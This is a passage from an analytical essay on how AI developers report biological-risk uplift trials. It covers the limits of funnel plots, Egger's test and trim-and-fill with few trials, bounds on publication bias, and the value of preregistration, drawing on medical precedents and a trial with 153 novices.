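Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed that the model probably fell short of the threshold, but objected that this judgment depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also suspected that one automated test had given the model too few resources to show its full ability. They criticised Anthropic for not reporting any independent assessment of the biological evidence before release, though it had obtained outside testing of the model's ability to speed up AI research. They recommended recruiting more experts and giving an independent assessor access to the unpublished data.

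Critics could raise these points because Anthropic had published the ratings and described the exercises. If the card had said only that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, outsiders would not have known that only three experts had rated the model, or that one of them had found it useless for chemistry.

The card is less informative about uplift trials. It cites them as part of the evidence and again in its conclusions, but it lists none among its evaluations and reports no comparison with a control group. Anthropic may have run a trial without reporting the result separately. More probably, the wording is left over from the June card, which has almost the same sentence in its conclusions. Readers can't tell whether a result is missing.

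### What threshold judgments are good for

Someone still has to decide whether to release a model, and a table of scores doesn't settle that. A policy that ties stricter safeguards to a level of ability, as Anthropic's original one did, eventually requires a yes-or-no judgment on whether a model has reached that level. Publishing the judgment also lets outsiders hold the company to its policy. If the developer says that a model crossed the threshold and then releases it without the promised protections, anyone can see the breach.

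Developers can also base a judgment on evidence that an uplift ratio leaves out. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic describes written trials as much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill, and says it is unsure how measured uplift translates into real danger. Experts who have questioned the model for days may notice a serious weakness, or a worrying strength, that the rubric misses. A developer that published a ratio of 2.53 without interpreting it could leave some readers too worried and others not worried enough.

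Combining different kinds of evidence also gives the developer discretion. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave less weight to impressive results from short tests because AI tends to do worse in real work than in measured tasks. That is a reasonable argument, and it favoured the less alarming judgment. Anthropic set out the main evidence on both sides and explained its conclusion, so readers can disagree with the weighting. If it had published only a one-line judgment, readers would not have known that it had weighted the evidence at all.

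The need for secrecy is the strongest reason to publish only a judgment. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks but gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive information, so even the developer may see little more than a judgment. Anthropic also keeps some of its biological thresholds and results private, although it shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners.

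The Opus 4 card gave group averages, a measure of spread and both limits without printing any part of a participant's answer. The exact size of each group and a definition of "±" would have made it more useful and taken about one more line. In most biological trials, a developer could publish that much alongside its judgment without giving an attacker any practical help, and the proposed STREAM standard would encourage this.

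## Why do funnel plots and trim-and-fill fail with so few trials?

Medical researchers have methods for detecting missing trials from the published results alone, the best known being the funnel plot, Egger's regression test and trim-and-fill. These methods mostly compare small trials with large ones, so they need a good number of both. Developers have published only a few uplift trials, most of them small, and the tasks and models differ between trials. Applying the methods to these trials would risk false alarms and would probably miss real suppression.

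### The funnel plot

A funnel plot is a scatter plot with one point per trial. The horizontal axis shows the measured effect, which for an uplift trial would be the logarithm of the uplift ratio. The vertical axis shows the standard error, reversed so that the most precise trials are at the top. Large trials have small chance errors, so their points cluster near the true effect, while those for small trials scatter widely on both sides. If every trial measures the same effect and is public, the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel.

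Now suppose that researchers publish only significant results. A large trial can reach significance with a modest effect, but a small one needs a big effect, so the published small trials lie to the right and the bottom left corner of the funnel is empty. If the true uplift ratio were 1.3, significant trials with a standard error of 0.2 would report a ratio of about 1.7 on average, and those with a standard error of 0.6 would report about 4.2. Such a steep rise in published ratios as trials got smaller would be good reason to suspect that other trials were missing.

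Funnel plots can also be asymmetrical for reasons other than publication bias. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, point out that small trials may recruit the patients most likely to benefit, or may use sloppier methods. They give the example of magnesium for heart attack patients. Small trials suggested that it saved lives, but a later trial of 58,050 people, ISIS-4, found no benefit. The funnel plot of all the trials is clearly asymmetrical (P < 0.001 on one test). Publication bias can't fully explain this, because many of the small trials were published even though the benefits they reported were not significant. Poor methods in those trials, or improvements in routine care such as the wider use of aspirin, could account for much of the difference between their results and those of ISIS-4.

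Readers of a funnel plot can also easily mistake chance for a pattern. Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, simulated what an observer could learn by counting the points on each side of the lower half of the plot. With ten trials and none missing, chance produces lopsided plots so often that the imbalance is informative only if all five of the smallest trials fall on the same side. Simmonds also measured how far the points lie from the centre. By this measure, with ten or fewer trials, even the most lopsided arrangement possible occurred by chance more than 5% of the time.

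### Egger's regression test

Egger's test replaces the visual judgment with a fitted line. If yᵢ is the log ratio from trial i and sᵢ is its standard error, the analyst fits

yᵢ/sᵢ = a + b × (1/sᵢ) + error

and checks whether the intercept a differs from zero. Multiplying through by sᵢ makes the meaning clearer:

yᵢ = b + a × sᵢ + error

Here b is the effect expected from a trial large enough to have no chance error, and a is the rate at which the measured effect rises as trials become less precise. If small and large trials show similar effects on average, a is close to zero. *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates* gives the test in this second form, with an extra term for real differences between studies.

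The analyst divides the estimate of a by its standard error to get a t value. Fitting the line means estimating both a slope and an intercept, so n trials leave n − 2 degrees of freedom. With fewer degrees of freedom, the t value must be larger to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 1.96 with very many trials, 2.31 with ten trials (eight degrees of freedom), and 3.18 with five trials (three degrees of freedom).

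*Gut microbiota-derived trimethylamine N-oxide and the incidence and recurrence of atrial fibrillation*, a meta-analysis of eight studies, reported a t value of 2.37 for Egger's test. With six degrees of freedom, P was 0.0555, just short of significance. The same t value would have given a P value of about 0.10 with five studies and about 0.02 with hundreds.

The estimate of a is very imprecise with only five trials. Suppose their standard errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. In the invented trial with group averages of 10 and 20, these correspond to groups of about 70 people down to about 8, which is a generous spread. If the results scatter around the line as much as chance predicts, the standard error of a is about 1.18, and a has to reach 3.18 × 1.18 = 3.75 to be significant. The fitted log ratio then has to rise by 0.4 × 3.75 = 1.5 from the largest trial to the smallest, which means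 the smallest trial's ratio has to be about 4.5 times the largest's. If the largest trial found a ratio of 1.7, the smallest would have to find about 7.6, which is impossible when the control group scores 25%.

The test does better if developers suppress every non-significant result. The surviving trials then lie just beyond the threshold for significance, close to a sloping line, and the small scatter makes the slope easier to detect. But the uplift record includes several null results, so developers as a group are not suppressing all of them.

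In Simmonds's simulations of meta-analyses with 5 to 100 studies, Egger's test had less than a 50% chance of detecting publication bias unless the bias was extreme or there were many studies, for example more than 50. Its chances fell further when the true effect varied moderately between studies. Sterne and colleagues advise against any test for funnel plot asymmetry with fewer than ten studies and warn that the minimum may be much higher when the studies differ a lot.

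A non-significant result from five trials is therefore almost no evidence about whether others are missing. In *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias*, Williamson and Gamble (2007) prefer not to treat such a result as reassuring when there are other reasons for suspicion.

### How trim-and-fill works

Trim-and-fill estimates how many trials are missing and what the average would be if they were included. Duval and Tweedie (2000), in *Trim and Fill*, assume that the missing trials are the ones with the lowest results. (An analyst who thinks the highest results are missing can reverse the signs.) The method has six steps:

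1. Find the centre by averaging all the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.
2. Subtract the centre from each result and rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the results to the right of the centre and call the total T. The estimated number of missing trials is L0 = [4T − n(n + 1)]/(2n − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number, with negative values counted as zero.
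4. Trim that many results from the far right.
5. Average the remaining results to get a new centre, then rank all the original results around it and estimate the number missing again. Repeat until the number stops changing.
6. Put the trimmed results back, and for each one add an imaginary trial at the same distance on the other side of the final centre, with the same standard error. Average everything.

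If nothing is missing, the ranks should split about evenly between the two sides. T is then n(n + 1)/4 on average, which makes L0 zero. When low results are missing, too many high ranks are on the right, and T rises.

Suppose five invented trials of equal precision have uplift ratios of 1.22, 1.25, 1.32, 2.34 and 2.59. Their log ratios are 0.20, 0.22, 0.28, 0.85 and 0.95, which average 0.50, a ratio of 1.65. The two results above this average are also the furthest from it, so they have ranks 4 and 5, which sum to a T of 9. L0 is (36 − 30)/9 = 0.67, which rounds to one missing trial.

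The analyst removes the highest result, and the other four have an average log ratio of 0.39, which is a ratio of 1.47. Ranking all five results by their distance from this new centre gives the same T, so the estimated number of missing trials stays at one. The analyst then reflects the highest ratio, 2.59, around 1.47 to create an imaginary trial with a ratio of 0.84, meaning that the model made people worse at the task. Adding this trial lowers the estimated uplift to a ratio of 1.47.

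Duval and Tweedie presented the method mainly as a way to test how sensitive an average is to missing studies, not as a way to recover those studies. Their caution was justified, because the result can depend heavily on the choice of estimator. They offer three estimators of the number of missing trials, including L0. For 13 trials comparing artemisinin drugs with quinine for severe malaria, the three estimators gave 0, 6 and 12 missing trials under a standard method of averaging. Adding six imaginary trials cut the odds ratio in favour of artemisinin from 1.62 to 1.13, and the effect was no longer significant.

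Trim-and-fill also tends to correct too little when many studies are missing. In one simulation, Duval and Tweedie removed the 10 studies with the lowest results from a set of 25, and the L0 estimator put the number missing at 4.6 on average. In simulations by the statistics blog Data Colada, trim-and-fill performed poorly even when its assumptions held. It seemed to work well only when so few studies were missing that there was little to correct.

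### Five trials with nothing missing

With five trials, we can list every possible outcome of trim-and-fill. Suppose that no results are missing and the analyst knows the true centre. Each result is then equally likely to fall to the left or right of it, whatever its rank, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. The formula becomes L0 = (4T − 30)/9, where T runs from 0, when every result is on the left, to 15, when every result is on the right.

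| Sum of ranks on the right (T) | Number of patterns | Estimated missing trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 19 | 0 |
| 9 or 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 11 to 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 14 or 15 | 2 | 3 |

If the side to check is chosen in advance, trim-and-fill estimates at least one missing trial in 13 of the 32 patterns (41%), although none are missing. An analyst who checks both sides will find a gap in 26 of the 32 (81%), because only a T of 7 or 8 gives an estimate of zero on both sides.

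In practice nobody knows the true centre, so the analyst has to use the average of the results. That makes false alarms rarer, because the results can't all be on one side of their own average. With five equally precise trials, the chance of a false alarm on a chosen side falls from 41% to about 15% in the first round, or about 30% if the analyst checks both sides. The first round also never finds more than one missing trial. To find two, T would have to be at least 11, but then the distances on the right would add up to more than those on the left, which is impossible when they are measured from the average. Later rounds can find more, because trimming moves the centre to the left.

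Estimating the centre also makes the method worse at detecting trials that are actually missing. If developers suppress the lowest results, the average of the published results rises, and those results look balanced around it. Even with a known centre, L0 can find at most three missing trials when five are public, so if developers had run 25 trials and published five, it would miss at least 17 of the other 20.

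Duval and Tweedie also devised a formal test for missing studies, based on another of their estimators, R0. The analyst works inward from the result furthest from the centre, counts how many results in a row lie to the right of the centre, and subtracts one. At the 5% level, the test detects missing studies only if R0 is above 3, so with five trials, all five would have to lie to the right. That happens by chance once in 32 times if the centre is known. If the centre is an average of some of the results, it can't happen, so the test can never detect a missing trial.

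### Why uplift trials are an especially bad case

A funnel plot of uplift trials would use numbers like these, most of which come from Anthropic's system cards. The last row is the Los Alamos laboratory trial.

| Model and task | Uplift ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, acquisition plan | 2.1, later 1.53 | 0.74, later 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, acquisition plan | 1.70 | 0.53 |
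| Claude Opus 4, acquisition plan | 2.53 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, virology protocol | 1.32 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4, virology protocol | 1.82 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology protocol | 1.97 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, creative biology | About 2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, probably virology protocol | About 1.7 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI's o1, laboratory work | 1.3, 1.5 or 3.0 | 0.29, 0.41 or 1.10 |

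The nine rows fall short of the guideline of ten, and several of them share participants or a task. For two rows, more than one ratio could be used. Many other trials can't be added because OpenAI reported differences in points and other developers gave only a verdict.

The points would also have too little vertical spread. Most of these trials had between about ten and a few dozen participants, so their standard errors are probably similar. If the standard errors were identical, all the points would lie on a horizontal line, and there would be no small trials to compare with large ones. Sterne and colleagues say not to test for asymmetry in that situation.

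Small differences in trial size hardly help. If five trials have standard errors spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.40, the smallest has more than half as many participants as the largest, and Egger's test would still not be significant unless its ratio was about four times as high. Adding the independent trial of 153 novices or Amazon's trial of more than 500 people would widen the range of standard errors on the plot. But those trials used different tasks and models, so a gap between them and the small trials could have many explanations.

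Some of the ratios are not independent, because Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 with the same internet-only group. If that group happened to contain weak participants, both ratios are too high. The averages and spreads in the card give a correlation of about 0.83 between the two log ratios if the three groups were the same size, whatever Anthropic meant by "±". Egger's test and trim-and-fill would count the ratios as two independent results, but for estimating a common average they are worth only about 1.1.

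Models also change between trials, and if newer models produce larger uplift, trim-and-fill can adjust for unpublished trials that don't exist. In the invented example, suppose the ratios of 1.22, 1.25 and 1.32 came from an older model and 2.34 and 2.59 from a newer one. Even with no trials missing, the "corrected" average would be 1.47, which is higher than every result for the older model and lower than both results for the newer one.

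Egger's test has a similar weakness. Sterne and colleagues give an example with three groups of studies, each with a different true effect. The test finds no sign of asymmetry in any single group, with all P values above 0.49, but gives a P value below 0.001 when the groups are combined.

An analyst could try to allow for progress in AI models by adding the model's release date to Egger's regression. With five trials, this would reduce the degrees of freedom from three to two and raise the t value needed for significance at the two-sided 5% level from 3.18 to 4.30.

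Using ratios creates another false signal. The standard error of a log ratio, calculated as for Claude Opus 4 above, depends on each group's standard error divided by its average. A control group that scores low by chance therefore makes the ratio larger and look less precise.

The invented trial with 23 people in each group shows how strong this effect is. The control group averages 10 and the other group 20, each with a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the control group happens to average 7, the ratio is 2.86 with a standard error of 0.47, and if it happens to average 13, the ratio is 1.54 with a standard error of 0.29. Repeating this trial many times and publishing every result would therefore produce a funnel plot with high ratios at the bottom and low ones at the top, just as publication bias does.

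The Los Alamos trial has the same problem. Its ratios of 1.3, 1.5 and 3.0 have standard errors of 0.43, 0.66 and 0.97 by the usual formula for yes-or-no outcomes, which is rough with so few people. On a funnel plot, these three points would look like a textbook case of publication bias, although they all come from one fully reported trial.

Medical statisticians face a similar problem with odds ratios, which are linked to their standard errors. Sterne and colleagues recommend tests that avoid this link. Analysts of uplift trials could plot the ratios against the number of participants, or use differences in scores, which are not linked to their standard errors in this way. Neither change would make up for the shortage of trials.

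Finally, analysts of drug trials usually know which side of the funnel to check, but AI developers may have reason to hide either high or low uplift. If some developers withhold alarming results and others withhold null ones, both sides of the funnel lose points and the plot can stay symmetrical. Sterne and colleagues warn that a funnel can look symmetrical despite publication bias, for example when the published findings point in different directions and the unpublished findings point in neither direction.

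Withholding both extremes would leave a different clue, because the published results would be too similar. Suppose developers publish only ratios that are significant but below 2.8. With a standard error of 0.35, the published log ratios must fall between 0.69 and 1.03, and they will vary less than a third as much as chance predicts. An analyst who knew the standard errors could notice this even with five trials. But real differences between models and tasks also add variation, which could easily hide the narrow spread.

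### What the number of trials would reveal

Other methods for dealing with missing studies also have problems here. The fail-safe number estimates how many unpublished studies it would take to overturn a significant combined result, but Schonemann and Scargle (2008) recount Scargle's earlier conclusion that the method can't be right because one of its central assumptions is wrong. Selection models describe how a study's result affects its chance of publication, but most versions that estimate this effect need many studies, according to Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*.

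A more useful approach for a few trials is to ask how bad the bias could be. In 2004 the statisticians Copas and Jackson worked out the largest bias that selection can cause when a given share of studies gets published. Henmi, Copas and Eguchi (2006), in *Confidence Intervals and P-values for Meta Analysis with Publication Bias*, restate the result. If p is the fraction of trials published and b is the bias in the average log ratio, then

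|b| ≤ σ̄ × φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/p

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the curve's area to its left. The factor σ̄ is the sum of 1/σᵢ divided by the sum of 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard error of trial i. If all the trials have the same standard error, σ̄ equals it.

Suppose the trials' estimated log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.35 and developers publish half their trials. Selection can then bias the average log ratio by at most 0.35 × φ(Φ⁻¹(½))/½ = 0.35 × 0.399/0.5 = 0.279. Since e^0.279 is 1.32, selection can inflate or deflate the average ratio by a factor of at most 1.32.

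When the standard errors are equal, the bound holds because no selection of a fraction p of the results can have a higher average than the top fraction p. For a standard normal distribution, the average of that top fraction is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/p. In the earlier example of a developer that publishes only significant results, the true ratio was 1.3 and about 11% of trials reached significance. Those trials averaged 2.35, which is 1.81 times the true ratio. This equals the bound for that fraction, because the significant results are the highest ones.

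True ratios also vary across models and tasks. Henmi and colleagues account for this by replacing each σᵢ² with sᵢ² + τ², where sᵢ is the trial's own standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true log ratios. Suppose τ is also 0.35, so true ratios typically differ from their average by a factor of about 1.4. Selection can then bias the estimate more, because more of the results are extreme.

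| Share of trials published | Largest distortion if all trials have the same true ratio | Largest distortion if true ratios vary (τ = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 in 16 | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |
| 1 in 2 | 1.32 times | 1.48 times |
| 1 in 5 | 1.63 times | 2.00 times |

Even without knowing p, an analyst can calculate how much developers would have to hide to change a conclusion. Suppose the published trials average a ratio of 2 and all have the same true ratio. For selection alone to have produced this average from models that give no uplift, developers would have had to publish only about 6% of their trials, or one in 17, which seems unlikely. A true ratio of 2.8, the upper end of the range that Anthropic treated as acceptable in 2025, would require far less selection. Developers would only have to publish the least alarming 40% of their trials, or five out of about 12.

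These figures leave out chance error. The average of five trials with standard errors of 0.35 has a standard error of 0.157, so its 95% confidence interval extends by a factor of 1.36 in each direction, slightly more than the worst bias from hiding half the trials. Henmi and colleagues extend the method to give confidence intervals that allow for both chance error and selective publication. In studies of passive smoking and lung cancer, they found that selective publication had probably not created the link, although the true risk might be lower than the published estimate.

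With very few trials, the bias can also exceed the bound by chance, because the bound applies to the average over many sets of trials. Williamson and Gamble simulated sets of five small trials in which the two least favourable results were left out. The bound was usually a little larger than the bias. But in one setting, where the treatment had no effect, the bias exceeded the bound by at least 0.228 on the log scale (a factor of about 1.26) in the worst 2.5% of cases.

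The bound also requires that large trials are at least as likely to be published as small ones. This assumption is usually reasonable in medicine, where a big trial is hard to hide, but it is less safe for AI developers. In the earlier example of a developer that publishes only results below 2.8 when the true ratio is 3, a trial had a 42% chance of publication. A trial with four times as many participants would have a 35% chance, because its estimate would be less likely to fall that far below the true ratio.

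Hu and colleagues found that selection based on statistical significance can also break this requirement. In simulations of one such rule, the bias usually exceeded the bound in more than a tenth of cases, even when the true effects varied little. They propose a wider bound that covers more kinds of selection, and in most of their simulations it was one to three times as wide as the original. The problem disappears if all the trials have the same standard error, because no trial then counts as larger than another. Equal trial sizes therefore make the original bound safer to use, even though they make a funnel plot uninformative.

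Medical reviewers have used the bound with as few as five trials. In a cancer review that Williamson and Gamble reanalysed, five trials reported deaths, and reviewers knew of four other eligible trials that did not. The five trials had a combined odds ratio of 0.70, which suggests that the treatment prevented deaths. After adjusting for the worst bias that the four missing results could cause, the odds ratio was 0.96, or almost no benefit.

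The calculation was possible because the reviewers knew how many results were missing. Nobody publishes how many uplift trials developers have run. The figure of 13 in 16 comes from interviews about studies that mostly weren't run by developers, and the other two fractions in the table are guesses. Each developer presumably knows how many trials it has started and could publish that number without revealing anything about the tasks or the answers.

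## Would preregistration solve the problem?

Preregistration would solve part of the problem. A developer that registers a dated plan before a trial can't choose its main measure, rubric or statistical test after seeing the scores, if someone later compares the plan with the report. But registering a plan doesn't ensure that the developer will publish the results. In the best-documented case from medicine, twice as many unfavourable trials went unpublished as were published in a misleading form.

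### What a plan has to fix

At least nine choices in an uplift trial can change the result or the way readers understand it.

| Item | What the developer writes down in advance | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and what happens if it changes | Testing several versions and reporting the most convenient |
| Safeguards | Which filters and refusals it will remove | Presenting a restricted model's score as the worst case |
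| Participants | Entry requirements, group sizes, treatment of dropouts | Stopping at a good moment, or excluding inconvenient people |
| Control tools | Permitted tools, and what happens to people who cheat | Shifting the comparison after the fact |
| Primary outcome | One main measure | Outcome reporting bias |
| Rubric | Every item and its weight | Regrading to suit the group averages |
| Analysis | The test and any correction for multiple comparisons | Picking the method that gives the preferred verdict |
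| Decision limit | The uplift that would call for stronger safeguards | Moving the threshold, or calling any result "mild" |
| Publication date | When the numbers will appear, whatever they are | Late reporting and, if the developer keeps its word, publication bias |

A preregistered plan would still have let Anthropic adopt a better rubric for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Researchers can depart from a plan for good reasons, and readers can then see the departure and ask for the result under the original plan.

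Writing down the decision limit also forces a developer to check whether its trial is big enough. In the invented trial, the control group averages 10 points and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the developer will call the model acceptable only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the uplift ratio lies below 2.8. To have an 80% chance of meeting that condition, the trial needs about 38 people per group if the true ratio is 1.3, and about 154 if it is 2. A developer planning on ten people per group would learn before starting that even a fairly unhelpful model would probably fail the test.

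### Complete records against published ones

Researchers can measure how far selective reporting distorts a field only if they have a full list of its trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for new drugs, because companies must submit the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to get approval. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, to the journal articles about them. Judging by the journals, 94% of the trials were positive, compared with 51% by the FDA's analysis. The published effects were 32% larger overall than those in the FDA's reviews, and 69% larger for one drug.

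Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise, under the same title, for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants.

| Trials that the FDA did not consider positive | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Published as not positive | 3 | 7 |

The FDA approved the newer drugs between 2008 and 2013, after leading medical journals and US law had begun to require registration. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, but concede that lawsuits and critical publications might have caused much of it anyway.

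Of the 30 newer trials listed, 22 have a number in a public registry, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. Six of the eight without a number never did. The difference is large, but registration may not be the cause. A company that doesn't intend to publish a trial has less reason to register it, and the unregistered trials may also be older.

All these trials had been preregistered in one sense, since the FDA receives a drug trial's plan before the trial starts. The companies could not hide a trial or switch its outcome without the agency knowing. But journal readers, who did not have the plans, still got a distorted picture.

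Registration may also reduce selective reporting within a trial. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. The 25 published from 2000 on were all registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. Unpublished trials can't easily explain the drop, because nearly all trials this large get published. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier investigators had been free to emphasize whichever measure showed a benefit. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so with the same freedom about half could have reported a success.

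The comparison is weaker than it looks. Many of the later trials may have been registered only after they began, since 18 of the 25 received their first funding before the ClinicalTrials.gov registry opened in 2000. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had begun to take a more direct part in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change.

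When trials are small, published results can differ greatly from the complete record. "Nudge units" are teams that test minor changes, such as rewording a government letter, to get more people to take something up. *RCTs to scale*, by DellaVigna and Linos, covers all 126 trials run by two of the largest American units, involving 23 million people. The nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudge trials published in academic journals. The paper estimates that selective publication, made worse by the low statistical power of the academic trials, explains about 70% of the difference. Most uplift trials also have low power.

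Registration seems to have made disappointing results more common among published medical trials. In uplift trials, it could make alarming results more common, because a developer hoping for a null result would have to commit to one main test instead of running 50 with a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

### Switched outcomes

Researchers who register a plan often report something else. The check of 67 trials in leading medical journals found that many planned outcomes were never reported. Of the 14 unfavourable trials of older antidepressants that were published in journals, 11 were presented as successes.

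Two trials of desvenlafaxine, one of the newer antidepressants, each failed on their main outcome. The only article about them pooled the two and used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out. This produced a significant benefit, which went into the abstract, while the separate null results began on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the original method, the benefit was only 0.10 standard deviations (P = 0.27), so the significant result depended on the change in how dropouts were handled.

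Both trials were in a public registry. Turner and colleagues caught the switch because they had the FDA's account of the planned analysis and compared it with the article. Nobody has that job for uplift trials. If developers start registering plans, someone will have to compare them with the system cards.

### The trial of 153 novices

The fullest test of preregistration in this field is Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They registered the design before participants began work in June 2025. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks with low-risk materials. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95%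 confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the model group would have brought the ratio to about 1.

The trial also produced a figure of 1.42, which is easy to mistake for the main result. It comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks to predict the uplift on a hypothetical typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the fact and say so. It is a sensible way to learn more from a trial in which so few people finished, but it estimates a different quantity from the registered analysis, and the two estimates point in opposite directions.

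Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, is less careful in its announcement, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The announcement reports the percentages for the main outcome and then puts the uplift for the average novice between 0.69 and 2.4. That range also comes from the added model, and the registered analysis gives a much wider one. Any reader can check this because the plan is public.

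The plan also mattered for how dropouts were handled. On one core task, 69% of the model group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and P was 0.059, just short of significance. Leaving out the 25 people who quit or missed too many sessions gives 80% against 63% and a P value of 0.025. Without a plan, a developer could have led with either result. Hong and colleagues had specified the analysis of all participants as the main one and reported both. They made no correction for testing four tasks separately, and with a Bonferroni correction neither P value would have been significant. A plan does not restrict how researchers describe their results, and Hong and colleagues still wrote in their discussion that AI access "did improve" performance on this task, citing the time and number of attempts people needed.

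The team registered its full statistical plan only after the trial had begun. After the trial had ended, it lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of the original level, because the quantities of material that participants received made the old target unrealistic. It also replaced the planned statistical test with one that works better when few people succeed. Such late changes would normally be suspicious, but the investigators, statistician and analysts did not yet know who had used AI, so they could not tell which group a change would favour.

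Preregistration did not make the result precise. The team chose its sample size assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. At the success rate observed in the internet group, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Developers were indirectly involved in the trial. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it, and staff at six companies helped with its design and operation. An advisory board authorised publication, and two of its ten members represented funders, one of them the Forum. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over how the team designed or ran the trial. Nothing suggests that the board interfered. But most developers would be happy to see a null result published, so the trial is not evidence of whether the board would have authorised publication of a fivefold uplift.

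### Fixing the meaning, and choosing the task

Developers can also settle in advance what a result would mean by collecting forecasts of it. Before the results of the novice trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experienced forecasters and biology experts to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Because these forecasts were made beforehand, nobody who has seen them can claim that experts expected a null result all along.

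Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a future repeat of the trial would change estimates of risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer could put similar questions to outside experts before its own trial. The developer would then find it harder to describe an uplift as "limited" if the experts had said beforehand that an uplift of that size would double the risk.

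A preregistered plan, however, cannot stop a developer from choosing a task on which its model is likely to do badly, or well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory trial used several of the same models, and the ratio there was 0.79. A company that wanted a reassuring result could preregister a laboratory trial so difficult that hardly anyone succeeds, follow the plan exactly and report no significant uplift. Outsiders can object to the task only if they see the plan, preferably before the results come out.

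The computer-based study also ran into two problems that a good plan should anticipate. Zhang and colleagues gave participants access to a new model that Anthropic released halfway through the study. They also stopped collecting data early on one set of problems because some participants had found the questions online. Both decisions seem reasonable, and the people collecting the data did not see results until the end. But if rules for adding new models and stopping early had been set in advance, readers would not have to rely on the researchers' account of these decisions.

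### Release schedules and changing models

The most practical objection to preregistration is that developers don't have time. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, while the participants had mostly used models from the Opus 4 generation. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years to design and complete.

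Tight release schedules are a good reason not to rely on long laboratory trials for release decisions, but a weak reason to skip preregistration. Anthropic's written trials gave participants two to four days, and a developer has to choose the task, the rubric and the groups before a trial can start, so recording those decisions in a plan adds little delay.

A developer can save more time by writing a standing protocol, one plan that it reuses for each model with only the version and dates changed. Readers could then compare models directly, and they would notice if a model had no result. Active Site intends to repeat its own method as models improve. But one of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the same group would perform differently six months later because they had become more used to working with AI. The developer could therefore measure a rise in uplift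 even if the model was no better. Running an older model alongside the new one would separate the two effects, but would require another group of participants.

Models can also change during a trial. Participants in the laboratory study gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Another interviewed expert found that a public model had started refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the old version. This is a serious problem for outside researchers, who depend on the developer for access, but a developer that runs its own trial can freeze the model.

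Developer-run uplift trials are harder to preregister because they often test an unfinished version of the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4. The plan can name that version and state how much better the final model can score on automated tests before the developer has to repeat the trial.

### Sealed plans

Much of the plan for a weapons-related trial could be public, even though a detailed plan might help an attacker. Hong and colleagues published their plan, although their tasks modelled steps in making a virus. In a written trial about planning an attack, the scenario and the rubric are sensitive, but the group sizes, the statistical test and the decision limit would not help an attacker. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested having advisory boards judge such risks and showing different audiences different amounts of detail.

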